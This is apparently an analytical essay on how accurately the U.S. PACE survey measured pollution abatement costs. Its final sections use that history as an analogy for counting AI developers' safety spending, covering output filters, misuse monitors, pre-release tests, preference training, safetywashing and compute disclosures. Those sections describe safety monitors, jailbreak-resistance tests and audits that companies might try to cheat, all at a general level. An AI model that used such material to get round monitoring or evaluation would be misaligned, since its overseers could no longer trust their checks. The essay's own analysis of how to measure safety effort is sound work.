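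Plants had spent years redesigning products and processes to pollute less. Gallaher and colleagues concluded that it was difficult to capture how these changes affected operating costs, because plants typically had no baseline to compare against.

The engineers' method couldn't recover these costs. A plant might have changed its process in 1990 and needed two extra workers ever since. By 2005, the engineers would find no device to count, the workers would look like ordinary production staff, and the manager who remembered the old process might have retired. Both the plant and the engineers would leave out the two workers' wages, so their figures would match even though both were too low.

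### Impossible answers and blank boxes

Besides the pretest, there is evidence on accuracy from a 1995 paper in which Streitwieser looked for signs of error in the individual returns from 1979 to 1993. The returns covered thousands of plants a year, but she had no independent estimates to compare them with.

One problem was that many boxes were blank in the data, on average 28.8 percent of a plant's boxes for 1984 to 1986 and 57.2 percent for 1988 to 1992. Much of the increase occurred because in 1988 the Census Bureau stopped filling in blanks on otherwise completed forms and began counting those blanks as zeros in the published totals.

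Many of these blanks probably meant zero. The 1988 form had 42 boxes for numbers, and a plant with no hazardous waste had no reason to fill in the boxes about it. So although half the boxes were empty, that doesn't mean half the spending was missing. But some plants presumably skipped a question because they couldn't work out the answer, and counting those blanks as zeros can only make the total too low.

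The Census Bureau estimated some missing operating costs, but its policy was not to estimate missing capital expenditure, because a plant that bought a scrubber last year probably won't buy another one this year. This policy is reasonable for a single plant, but it meant that when a large plant didn't respond, its capital data stayed missing.

Streitwieser also compared plants' abatement spending with their total spending in other Census Bureau surveys. Abatement capital was larger than total capital at roughly 6 percent of investing plants. Abatement depreciation was larger than total depreciation at nearly 5 percent of the plants reporting any from 1979 to 1982, and at 10 percent from 1984 to 1988. Very few plants gave impossible answers for labor or materials.

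Many of the errors in capital were large. In about half of the impossible cases, abatement capital was more than twice the total.

This check can catch only extreme cases. If a plant spent $50 million in total and reported a $12 million production line as abatement when only $2 million of that went to abatement, its answer would still look possible.

Streitwieser concluded that plants found it far harder to measure abatement capital than labor or materials. The pretest seems to show the opposite, since capital matched best. This is most likely because the pretest's capital was almost all treatment equipment, whereas the older surveys included many process changes that plants had to divide between abatement and production. Some of the difference is probably also due to plants leaving abatement out of their totals in the other survey.

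She recommended checking abatement spending against total spending every two or three years. The 2005 form made this easier because it had every plant report its total capital expenditure, so the Census Bureau no longer had to match two surveys to find plants that reported spending more on abatement than in total.

### Do the errors cancel out?

Gallaher and colleagues concluded that the differences between plants' answers and the engineers' estimates "appear to be largely offsetting" and did not significantly bias national totals. They were more cautious about individual plants, where the errors clearly mattered.

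The visitors found no sign that plants were deliberately overstating or understating their costs, and the mistakes went in both directions. One plant left out all its waste disposal costs, while another overstated its annual costs by about 40 percent because it included its whole sewer bill, which was mostly for clean water. Unrelated mistakes like these should largely cancel out over thousands of plants.

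But mistakes that many plants share don't cancel out. Suppose each plant's answer is typically wrong by 50 percent in either direction, and the errors are unrelated. For *n* plants of similar size, the typical error in their combined total is:

50% / √*n*

That is about 12 percent for 18 plants and less than half a percent for 15,000. But if every plant also leaves out a tenth of its costs, the total will be about 10 percent too low no matter how many plants respond. Plants could easily leave out unmetered electricity and short maintenance tasks, and the larger pilot led Becker and Shadbegian to suspect that plants were leaving out whole classes of costs.

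Editing can also bias the total. Gallaher and colleagues point out that an analyst can probably spot a cost that a plant has wrongly included, because the figure looks too high for a plant of that type and size. A missing cost is harder to notice. If the Census Bureau removes more wrongly included costs than it adds missing ones, the total will be too low, even if the original errors cancelled out.

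In their later paper, Gallaher and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of 18 plants is too small for statistical inference, and that plants willing to volunteer may generally take more care over their answers. About a third of the respondents had also completed an earlier PACE survey. The ten plants in the steel, petroleum, paper and power industries received instructions with examples written for their own industry. A typical plant that was legally required to respond might have done worse, although the 2005 instructions had more examples overall.

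The conclusion about national totals is therefore plausible for end-of-pipe equipment, but 18 volunteers aren't enough to establish it. The pretest provides hardly any evidence either way about prevention, because prevention made up only about 2 percent of the capital that the pretest plants reported, compared with 36 percent of the national total for 2005.

RTI could have recruited a few plants that had recently changed a production process and asked the equipment suppliers what a conventional version would have cost. The test would have been small and wouldn't have worked where suppliers no longer sold a conventional version. But it would have checked the figures that plants found hardest to estimate, rather than the price of a new treatment system at a power station.

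## Checking reported costs against plants' output and total costs

The engineers who visited the pretest plants could price only the abatement they could see. A plant's total costs also include abatement that nobody labeled as environmental, such as the wages of two extra workers on a cleaner production line. Economists have used total costs, or output, to check PACE figures for hundreds of plants at once.

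### The dollar-for-dollar test

Suppose two paper mills make the same amount of paper, pay the same prices and are equally well run. One reports $2 million of operating costs for abatement and the other $3 million. If both reports are complete and abatement doesn't affect the rest of the mill, the second mill's total costs should be $1 million higher.

With data on many plants, a researcher can estimate this relationship with a regression:

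total cost = a + b × reported abatement cost + c × output + other factors

The other factors include wages and fuel prices. The coefficient b is how much total cost rises with each extra dollar of reported abatement spending at a given level of output, so it should be 1 for these two mills.

If b is 1.5, each reported dollar comes with 50 cents of other costs. Plants may have left those costs out of their answers, or abatement may have made production less efficient, a cost the PACE survey didn't cover. For example, a mill close to its monthly limit for water pollution may have to cut production for a few days. If a mill that makes $200 million of paper a year stops for two days, it loses about $1.1 million in sales, though it saves some money on materials and energy.

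If b is 0.5, plants may have reported ordinary production costs as abatement, or they may have reported correctly and saved money elsewhere. PACE recorded operating costs before subtracting cost offsets, so a plant that recovered chemicals and bought less of them would bring b below 1 even if it reported correctly.

The test can only detect missing costs that rise or fall with the reported ones. If every plant leaves out $100,000 of its manager's time, however much it spends on scrubbers, b is still 1.

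### Productivity at mills and refineries

Gray and Shadbegian (1994), in *Pollution Abatement Costs, Regulation and Plant-Level Productivity*, ran a version of this test on 1979 to 1990 data from 117 paper mills, 101 oil refineries and 51 steel mills. They matched each plant's PACE returns to the Census Bureau's confidential records of its output, labor, materials and capital.

They used total factor productivity, a plant's output relative to all its inputs combined, instead of total cost. Abatement lowers this measure because it adds to a plant's inputs but not to its measured output. A mill that uses 3 percent of its inputs for abatement should therefore be about 2 percent less productive than a similar mill that uses 1 percent. If the gap is larger, each dollar of reported abatement spending goes with more than a dollar of lost productivity.

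Gray and Shadbegian measured abatement by its operating costs, which included depreciation. A year's capital expenditure would have been less useful, because production depends on all the abatement equipment a plant has, not only what it bought that year.

They found that an extra $1 of reported abatement costs was associated with a drop in productivity worth $1.74 at paper mills, $1.35 at refineries and $3.28 at steel mills. Taken at face value, the steel estimate means that abatement cost steel mills more than three times what the mills reported. But the estimates were imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for steel runs from about $0.97 to $5.59, so even the steel estimate is just about consistent with accurate reporting.

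The results also depended on how Gray and Shadbegian adjusted for plant size. In an earlier study, they divided each year's abatement costs by the same year's output, and the figures were $2.26, $2.38 and $4.19. When demand is strong, a mill makes more paper with the same equipment, so its productivity rises. Its abatement costs usually change more slowly, so they fall as a share of output. Productivity and the cost share then move in opposite directions even if abatement has no effect on productivity. In the later study, they divided by a fixed measure of capacity, based on the plant's two best years. They also added five years of data, so the change of method may not explain the whole drop.

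If plants all leave out the same share of their costs, the figure should be above $1. Shadbegian and Gray (2003), in *Pollution Abatement Expenditures and Plant-Level Productivity*, give an example in which half the plants spend 1 percent of their inputs on abatement and the other half spend 3 percent, but all of them report only half of what they spend, or 0.5 and 1.5 percent. Productivity differs between the two groups by two points and reported spending by only one, so each reported dollar appears to cost $2. Multiplying the reported costs by two would give the correct total.

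### Ten hidden dollars

Joshi, Krishnan and Lave (2001), in *Estimating the Hidden Costs of Environmental Regulation*, got a much larger figure for steel. Using data from 55 mills, they estimated that a $1 increase in the visible cost of regulation was associated with a $10 to $11 increase in total cost, with the other $9 to $10 in accounts not labeled as environmental.

This estimate is hard to believe as a measure of what plants forgot to report. In Gray and Shadbegian's sample, steel mills' reported abatement costs averaged about 1.2 percent of their output. If each reported dollar represented ten or eleven dollars of actual costs, abatement would have cost about 13 percent of the value of output. The estimate applies only to an additional dollar of reported costs, so the true total could be much lower, but a mill would still have trouble overlooking costs of that size.

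The form of the equation may be part of the explanation. *The Cost of Environmental Protection* (Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, 1998) describes an earlier version of the steel study, which gave a range of $7 to $12. Its model assumed that a 1 percent increase in regulatory costs raised total costs by the same percentage at every mill, estimated at 0.3 percent. If a mill has total costs of $100 million and regulatory costs of $3 million, another 1 percent of regulatory costs is $30,000 and 0.3 percent of total costs is $300,000, so each extra dollar of regulatory costs raises total costs by $10. At a mill with the same total costs but only $300,000 of regulatory costs, each extra dollar would raise total costs by $100. There's no obvious reason why the hidden cost per dollar should be ten times higher at a mill that does a tenth as much abatement.

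### Comparing each plant with itself

Morgenstern and colleagues instead assumed that an extra dollar of reported abatement spending has roughly the same effect at every plant in an industry. They estimated how much that dollar changes a plant's other costs. The change should be zero if the reports are accurate and abatement doesn't affect production. Adding the reported dollar to this change gives the effect on total cost.

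They estimated this with two models. The pooled model compares all the plants in an industry with one another. The fixed-effects model allows each plant its own normal level of costs, so its estimate depends on how costs change at the same plant over time.

| Industry | Increase in total cost per reported dollar, pooled | Increase, fixed effects | Standard error, fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
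| Pulp and paper | $0.92 | $0.38 | $0.27 |
| Plastics | $0.87 | $1.38 | $0.70 |
| Petroleum | $2.56 | $1.59 | $0.59 |
| Steel | $2.98 | $0.93 | $0.47 |
| Average | $1.57 | $0.73 | $0.21 |

They preferred the fixed-effects figures and found no evidence that reported costs were understated. Only the figure for pulp and paper differed significantly from $1, and it suggested that reported costs were too high. *The Cost of Environmental Protection* (2001), an abstract from their research institute, gives a different average, 82 cents with a standard error of 42 cents.

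The 73-cent average is a poor guide to the national total because Morgenstern and colleagues gave the most weight to the most precise estimates. Pulp and paper got about 59 percent of the weight but had only 16 percent of the four industries' abatement spending, while petroleum got 12 percent of the weight and had 53 percent of the spending. Weighting the same four estimates by spending gives an average of about $1.24, with a standard error of about 34 cents. That would mean PACE costs were slightly too low instead of too high, though neither average differs significantly from $1.

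They also studied seven industries with less abatement spending, and some of the estimates were extreme. For motor vehicles, each reported dollar of abatement spending was associated with more than $20 of total cost. They suspected that this figure included the cost of making cars that pollute less on the road. PACE excludes that cost, as it does the cost of low-sulfur gasoline, but a plant's total costs still include it.

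### Badly run plants and inaccurate answers

The pooled and fixed-effects estimates differ so much partly because plants that spend more on abatement may also be more expensive to run for other reasons.

Suppose a modern mill has $100 million of ordinary costs and $2 million of abatement costs, and an old mill making the same amount of paper has $110 million and $3 million. Both report their abatement costs perfectly, and abatement has no effect on production. The old mill's total costs are $11 million higher and its abatement costs are $1 million higher, so comparing the two mills suggests that each dollar of reported abatement adds $11 to total costs. If a new rule then raises the old mill's abatement costs to $4 million, its total costs rise from $113 million to $114 million. Comparing the old mill's costs before and after the rule gives the correct figure of $1.

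Gray and Shadbegian checked whether lasting differences between plants explained their result by adding each plant's productivity five years earlier to their regression. Their figures fell to $1.51 for paper, $1.04 for oil and $2.36 for steel, so these differences seemed to explain only part of the result. But earlier abatement would have lowered earlier productivity, so controlling for earlier productivity could also remove some of the real effect.

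Comparing a plant with itself has a different weakness. Most differences in abatement costs are between plants (81 percent of the variation among Gray and Shadbegian's paper mills), so this method discards most of the useful information. What remains may be largely reporting error. If the errors are random, the coefficient in the simple regression tends toward:

b × variance of true costs / (variance of true costs + variance of errors)

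Suppose the true b is 1 and the variance of the errors is 0.25. If the variance of true costs between plants is 1, comparing plants gives an estimate of 0.8. If the variance within plants over time is only 0.25, comparing each plant with itself over time gives an estimate of 0.5. A researcher could conclude that plants had greatly overstated their costs when they had only made random errors in reporting them.

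When Gray and Shadbegian compared each plant with itself over time, their own estimates fell to $0.55 for paper, $0.97 for oil and $2.76 for steel. None of these differed significantly from zero. They saw reporting errors as a possible reason for the drop.

Morgenstern and colleagues rightly reply that some errors last for years, such as a plant always leaving out the cost of its fans, and that these cancel out when the plant is compared with itself over time. They also argue that random errors would push their estimated effect on other costs toward zero, so the true savings at paper mills must be even larger than they found.

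The second reply doesn't seem right. Other costs were presumably calculated by subtracting reported abatement from total costs, since the plants' records didn't separate the two. If a plant's reports were pure noise, its total costs wouldn't change when it happened to report $1 million more, so its other costs would appear to fall by $1 million. This would push the estimate toward minus $1 rather than zero, making abatement look free. Reporting errors could therefore explain some of the apparent savings at paper mills.

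### Missing costs or lower productivity

Even a reliable estimate above $1 wouldn't show whether plants had left costs out or whether abatement had made production less efficient. To learn more, Shadbegian and Gray used PACE data in their 2003 paper to divide each plant's labor, materials and capital into a production part and an abatement part. They then estimated how much each part added to output at 68 paper mills, 55 refineries and 27 steel mills.

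Abatement workers don't make paper, so adding one should leave output unchanged. If output falls, abatement may be getting in the way of production, or the mill may be underreporting its abatement costs. Suppose a mill reports only two of every four abatement workers it has. The other two appear in the data as production workers, though they make no paper. The more abatement workers such a mill reports, the less productive its other workers appear.

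Shadbegian and Gray acknowledged that they couldn't distinguish the two explanations. They argued that the disagreement is partly about words, since one could call lost output an unreported abatement cost. The distinction still matters to people who use the survey. Better instructions could help plant staff remember to count abatement workers, but they wouldn't capture lost output, because the form has no question about it.

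Treating abatement costs as a single item, they estimated that $1 of abatement was associated with a productivity loss of $3.11 at paper mills and $1.80 at refineries. For steel, the paper gives $5.98 in the abstract and $5.09 in the results. When they compared each plant with itself over time, the effect for steel changed direction and the effect for refineries became much larger. They had no clear explanation for these changes.

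Shadbegian and Gray's conclusion is milder in the published version, *Pollution abatement expenditures and plant-level productivity* (2005). They found that abatement spending added little or nothing to output but didn't significantly reduce the productivity of the plant's other inputs. This is some evidence against both large losses and large omissions, because either should have made the other inputs look less productive. It isn't conclusive, since imprecise data can also hide an effect.

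| Study | Paper | Oil | Steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and Shadbegian, between plants | $1.74 | $1.35 | $3.28 |
| Gray and Shadbegian, same plant over time | $0.55 | $0.97 | $2.76 |
| Joshi and colleagues | – | – | $10–11 |
| Morgenstern and colleagues, pooled | $0.92 | $2.56 | $2.98 |
| Morgenstern and colleagues, same plant over time | $0.38 | $1.59 | $0.93 |
| Shadbegian and Gray (2003), between plants | $3.11 | $1.80 | $5.09 or $5.98 |

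The estimates for steel range from 93 cents to $11, so this table is not a sound basis for correcting a PACE total. It does suggest that comparisons between plants exaggerate hidden costs, because all six figures that compare each plant with itself over time are lower than the matching figures between plants. Outside the table, though, the same-plant figure was higher for plastics in Morgenstern and colleagues' study and for refineries in Shadbegian and Gray's 2003 paper.

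### Cleaner processes that save money

Integrated process changes could push the estimates in either direction. A cleaner line may waste less material, which lowers total costs and pulls b below 1. But if a plant can't identify the line's running costs and leaves them out of its reported abatement costs, b rises.

In 2003, Shadbegian and Gray separated out plants that had put an unusually large share of their abatement capital into process changes. These plants were 4.4 percent more productive in paper and 5.4 percent more productive in steel, with almost no difference in oil. However, each dollar of abatement they reported also seemed to cost them more, although the difference was significant only for paper. Shadbegian and Gray had expected the opposite, and suggested that these plants may have understated their operating costs. In the 2005 version they found little evidence of significant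 differences between such groups, so understatement is only a reasonable suspicion. The higher productivity doesn't show that cleaner processes pay for themselves, since well-run plants may simply be more likely to choose them.

Plants that can cut pollution cheaply may do so voluntarily, which makes abatement look less costly than it would be for plants forced to do it by regulators. To avoid this bias, Berman and Bui (1998), in *Environmental Regulation and Productivity*, studied air pollution rules for oil refineries around Los Angeles. Refineries can't choose when a local rule takes effect, so they used those dates to estimate the cost of the rules between 1979 and 1992, with refineries in other regions as a comparison group.

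Each rule cost an average of $3 million per refinery when it took effect, and another $5 million when it became stricter. Yet productivity at the Los Angeles refineries rose sharply from 1987 to 1992, while it fell at refineries elsewhere. Berman and Bui concluded that abatement may be productive, so reported costs could greatly overstate the net cost of regulation.

The refineries may have reported their spending correctly, since a refinery that spends $5 million and later saves $4 million has still spent $5 million. Some of the rise in productivity may have been a recovery from an earlier drop, which happened mostly before the rules took effect. By 1992, productivity at these refineries had only returned to the national average. They also processed heavy California crude oil, so changes in local oil markets could have affected them differently from other refineries.

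If the cleaner equipment paid for itself, it's strange that refiners elsewhere didn't buy it. Berman and Bui suggest that those refiners may have delayed because of uncertainty, which can be reasonable when an investment is hard to reverse. Gray and Shadbegian are more skeptical of such arguments in general, pointing out that a firm free to innovate in any direction might have found even larger savings.

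### Younger plants and later studies

New plants generally face stricter rules than existing ones. A company may therefore keep an old, inefficient plant running to avoid building a new one, and no plant will report the lost efficiency as an abatement cost. An average across all plants could also hide a heavier burden on newer ones. In *Costs of Air Quality Regulation*, Becker and Henderson studied how ozone rules affected the timing and size of investments and the operating costs of makers of organic chemicals and plastic products. Gallaher and colleagues list their work among the studies suggesting that PACE doesn't capture all the costs of abatement.

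In *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) measured the effect of regulation without using reported abatement costs. They used nearly 1.2 million yearly observations of plants from 1972 to 1993. Among polluting plants that stayed open, productivity was about 2.6 percent lower under stricter air quality rules. The paper mills in Gray and Shadbegian's sample reported abatement costs, including those for water and waste, of about 1.5 percent of output. This suggests that regulation cost more than plants reported, but the two samples are too different to use the gap to estimate what PACE missed.

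Researchers kept using PACE returns after the survey stopped. Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian used them in 2013 to study whether environmental rules burden small businesses disproportionately. But the data in Gray and Shadbegian's studies end in 1990 and those in Berman and Bui's end in 1992, before the form was redesigned, so these studies can't show whether the examples and reminders on the 2005 form made plants' answers more complete.

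### Measuring lost output without splitting costs

In all the studies that use PACE costs, somebody at the plant first had to decide which costs were abatement. Färe and colleagues avoid that step by treating electricity and pollution as joint outputs of a power station. They compare the most electricity it could generate if it were free to pollute with the most it could generate at its actual level of pollution:

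abatement cost = price × (highest output if free to pollute − highest output at actual pollution)

Suppose three power stations have the same equipment, staff and fuel, and electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour.

| Station | Electricity, megawatt-hours | Sulfur dioxide, tons |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 900,000 | 4,000 |
| C | 800,000 | 4,000 |

Station A shows that these inputs can produce 1,000,000 megawatt-hours without pollution limits, and Station B shows that they can produce 900,000 with 4,000 tons of sulfur dioxide. Station C's abatement cost is the difference, 100,000 megawatt-hours, or $4 million. Station C also generates 100,000 megawatt-hours less than B with the same pollution, but the model counts that shortfall as ordinary inefficiency and excludes it from the abatement cost.

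With this method, nobody has to decide how much of a boiler or a worker's day was for abatement. Because it counts only the electricity left after the station has met its own needs, it also includes the electricity that scrubbers use, which the power stations in the pretest left out. But adding the $4 million to the station's reported operating costs would count some costs twice, because the workers and energy used for abatement are among the inputs that could have generated more electricity.

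However, the method requires much more data. A researcher needs each plant's output, emissions, capital, staff and fuel, including the fuel's sulfur and ash content, for enough similar plants to estimate the highest possible output. Färe and colleagues describe power stations as a unique case because all of this data was public. For factories, a researcher would have to match confidential Census Bureau records to EPA's emissions data.

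The method also assumes that all the plants could use the same technology, that none can produce without polluting, and that a plant can always cut pollution by reducing output in proportion. It also assumes that the gap between B and C is inefficiency. If C generates less because its scrubber keeps breaking down, the model excludes that loss even though it is a cost of abatement. The result can also depend heavily on one unusual plant. If A generates more only because it has better managers, the estimated abatement cost for B and C is too high.

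*Environmental Regulation, Abatement, and Productivity*, a Census Bureau working paper, applies related models to paper mills and oil refineries from 1974 to 2000. It estimates that abatement caused substantial but slowly shrinking productivity losses.

That trend is hard to interpret because these models need dirty plants for comparison, just as a PACE respondent needed the price of a dirtier machine. If station A installs B's equipment and its output falls to 900,000 megawatt-hours, no station in the data generates more than that. The estimated cost of abatement then drops from $4 million to zero at B and C, although neither station has changed.

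## Sorting AI safety work into separate controls and embedded work

To estimate what a plant gave up by polluting less, economists need a dirtier plant to compare it with. Similarly, anyone adding up an AI developer's safety spending needs to compare it with the model the company would have built, and the money it would have spent, without safety concerns. This is easy to picture for some safety work, because the company could stop the work and still have the same model. It is much harder when the company made the model safer by changing how it was trained.

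Nobody seems to have published a comparison between AI safety spending and the PACE survey. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) comes closest, comparing carbon permits with permits for computing power. The PACE comparison is therefore an analogy rather than an established view, and it does not hold in several respects.

### Filters, monitors and tests

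A separate safety control is safety work that a developer can remove without changing how it builds the model. An output filter checks a finished model's answers and blocks harmful ones, such as instructions for making a weapon. Misuse monitoring searches customers' activity for signs of crime or abuse, so that the company can step in. Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous abilities or behavior before the public can use it.

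Filters and monitors are much like scrubbers. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing power (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). At that rate, monitoring a job that costs $1 million to run would add $200,000. OpenAI would save that amount if it turned the monitoring off, so the baseline is zero and the full $200,000 is a safety cost.

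Testing fits less well because a test doesn't make a model safer, just as a gauge in a chimney doesn't clean the smoke. It helps only if the developer responds by fixing the model, adding safeguards or holding the model back. Companies have at least written down when they would act. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI research group METR, lists twelve companies with published safety policies. The policies METR studied first all set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon.

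PACE counted pollution monitoring as abatement in 1994 and 2005, so by analogy, testing would count as AI safety spending. But some tests have a second use. A company that checks whether its model can carry out a cyberattack also learns how well the model writes code, which it would want to know anyway.

### Training, data and interpretability

Embedded safety work uses the same training, data or research that makes the model useful. In preference training, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. Data filtering removes unwanted material, such as abusive text, before the model learns from it. Both methods change the model, so a developer can't remove them afterward as it could a filter added to the finished model.

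Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does. Only some of this research is embedded. Examining a finished model for signs of deception, without changing it, is closer to testing. But if researchers use what they learn to fix a training method, the fix may well make the model both safer and more capable.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, makes a roughly similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them, while the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how carefully the developer trains the model and how well it can see what is happening inside.

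### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

The best-known early example of embedded work is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started with GPT-3, which continued whatever text it was given and often failed to do what the user wanted. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers. The team trained a second model to predict those rankings, then used its predictions as a score to train GPT-3 further.

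InstructGPT was both safer and more useful than GPT-3. On tasks where the model should have used only the information supplied, it made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time. They preferred InstructGPT's answers even when it had less than a hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the full-sized GPT-3.

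The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, which added less than 2 percent to the 3,640 that GPT-3 had taken. (A petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at a quadrillion operations a second.) This comparison excludes the contractors' pay and the experiments along the way.

A count by team would treat all of this project's spending as safety spending, because the project came from OpenAI's alignment team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend. PACE's primary purpose test would count none of it, because the test excludes projects that pay for themselves. A company with no safety concerns would surely also have wanted a model that its customers preferred, and Ouyang and colleagues thought that, for their customers' tasks, more work of this kind was a better investment than a larger model.

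The training initially made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. A budget wouldn't include this loss, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training material into the new training, but the model still lagged on some tests.

An alignment tax of this kind resembles the output a factory loses when a pollution control slows its production line. PACE also left out that lost output. Extra compute that a developer uses only to recover abilities lost in safety training is more like an ordinary abatement cost. It is incremental, like the extra fuel a boiler burns because of its scrubber.

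Data filtering can similarly reduce a model's performance. Ouyang and colleagues describe earlier work in which Ngo and colleagues removed documents likely to lead a model to write harmful text. The resulting model wrote less of it but was slightly worse at predicting language.

InstructGPT also shows that training a model to be useful can work against safety. When users asked for respectful answers, it produced about 25 percent fewer toxic ones than GPT-3. But when they asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's, because it was better at following instructions. Even if the exact cost of the training were known, it would be hard to decide what share of the training reduced risk.

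### Safety scores that rise with ability

A developer who measures results instead of spending to avoid this problem can still be misled, as Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safetywashing*. They scored a few dozen language models on general ability, using tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then calculated how closely the models' results on various safety tests correlated with that score. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the safety test and the ability score ranked the models identically.

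| Safety test | A high score means the model... | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | gives answers people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists prompts meant to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
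| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so TruthfulQA tracked general ability more closely than many ability tests did. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety tests were highly correlated with ability. A company could raise its scores on those tests just by training a bigger model, then present the improvement as safety progress, which they call "safetywashing".

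If a company's new model scores ten points higher on TruthfulQA, the baseline problem is to estimate how much it would have gained without any safety work. Researchers can get closer to an answer by testing one model with and without a safety technique. Ren and colleagues note that norms for such comparisons have been weak in practice because later researchers tend to ignore them.

Ren and colleagues studied tests, not budgets, and a high correlation doesn't prove that a particular safety project was worthless. They also used early models, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, so the exact percentages may not hold today. They recommended rechecking the tests regularly as training methods changed.

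*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Under the simple rules Gan tested, which hold each share constant, committing compute to safety before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside unless that research also advances capabilities. In that case, reserving more compute for safety could presumably bring dangerous abilities sooner. So a developer's total safety compute may matter less than how much of it is embedded.

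### How companies and outsiders count

Companies' statements about their safety work are often too vague to sort into separate controls and embedded work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks, informing the public about them, and advocating for regulation. "Efforts" could mean money, staff time or compute.

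Anthropic later proposed tracking how developers allocate their compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and said that outside evaluators would verify its own figures. It estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

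The meaning of the 6 percent figure depends on how Anthropic classified embedded work. If Anthropic counted only research with no benefit to capabilities, the figure is a minimum for safety's share of compute. If it also counted preference training and data filtering, very little compute went to other safety work. A company could also devote 6 percent of its compute and a much larger share of its staff to safety, since reading a model's answers for signs of deception takes far less compute than training the model.

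Outsiders have mostly counted people and publications. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimates staffing and concludes that the people focused on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". Because her estimate is based on safety-oriented roles, it would miss an engineer who spends a day a week filtering training data, much as PACE respondents missed the operators who checked small air filters. It would also count a safety researcher in full even if half of their work made the model more useful.

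*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* analyzes the titles of companies' publications. An AI model estimated how likely each title was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The analysts rounded the safety probability to yes or no, so a publication with a 60 percent chance of being about safety counts in full and one with a 40 percent chance doesn't count. The 1992 PACE fallback had the same all-or-nothing weakness. The InstructGPT paper's title doesn't include the word "safety" or "alignment", so a count like this could easily put it under capabilities.

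The most detailed method comes from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want companies to log every computing job, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the results. Their example of a disclosure looks like this:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
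| Serving customers | 21% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Safeguard classifiers (monitors for misuse) | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |

Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They list data filtering among the main examples. They therefore include embedded safety work in the 64 percent of compute they assign to capabilities, but list misuse monitors separately. If a tenth of the capabilities compute in their example also served safety, that would be 6.4 percent of the total, more than either the monitors or the other research.

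This rule is stricter than the PACE test because it depends on a project's effects rather than its purpose. A factory following the same rule would have reported only abatement spending that didn't help production, which would have left little besides scrubbers and other end-of-pipe controls.

The strictness suits Dean and Larsen's aim of verifying that companies are limiting their capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026) explain the reasoning in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*. If a limit wrongly includes some harmless work, the company has a little less compute for that work, but if it wrongly leaves out capabilities work, the company can keep advancing capabilities. They therefore prefer to overcount capabilities work, and they say the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification.

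But the rest of such a disclosure should not be read as the company's safety effort. Dean and Larsen think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error is tolerable in a figure of 64 percent, but it is larger than the 4 percent for monitors and nearly as large as monitors and other research combined.

### Research and shared benefits

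PACE excluded research and development, but much AI safety work is research. A plant manager could buy a proven scrubber from a catalog, whereas AI developers are still trying to find out which methods work.

The exclusion would also remove most of what developers spend on building models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. A survey that treated the final runs as production and excluded everything else would miss about 90 percent of this compute, including any safety research it supported.

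Safety research also differs from a scrubber because competitors can use the techniques a company publishes, while a scrubber cleans only one plant's smoke. Amodei describes this sharing as part of Anthropic's strategy. A small safety budget at one company could make many companies' models safer, and a company that copies the technique might report almost no safety spending of its own.

### Risk without a unit

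An inspector can measure a plant's sulfur dioxide in tons at the chimney. If a paper mill changes its process and nobody can say how much of the cost was abatement, the mill can still show that its emissions fell. An AI developer can't show a fall in risk the same way, because there is no agreed unit for the risk a model poses.

Compute is easy to measure, but as the World Economic Forum article puts it, "Compute is not harm." Test scores don't solve the problem either, because someone would have to decide how to weigh improvements on some tests against worse results on others. In Ren and colleagues' results, more capable models avoided more misconceptions but also tended to be more sycophantic and to answer more questions about biological weapons correctly.

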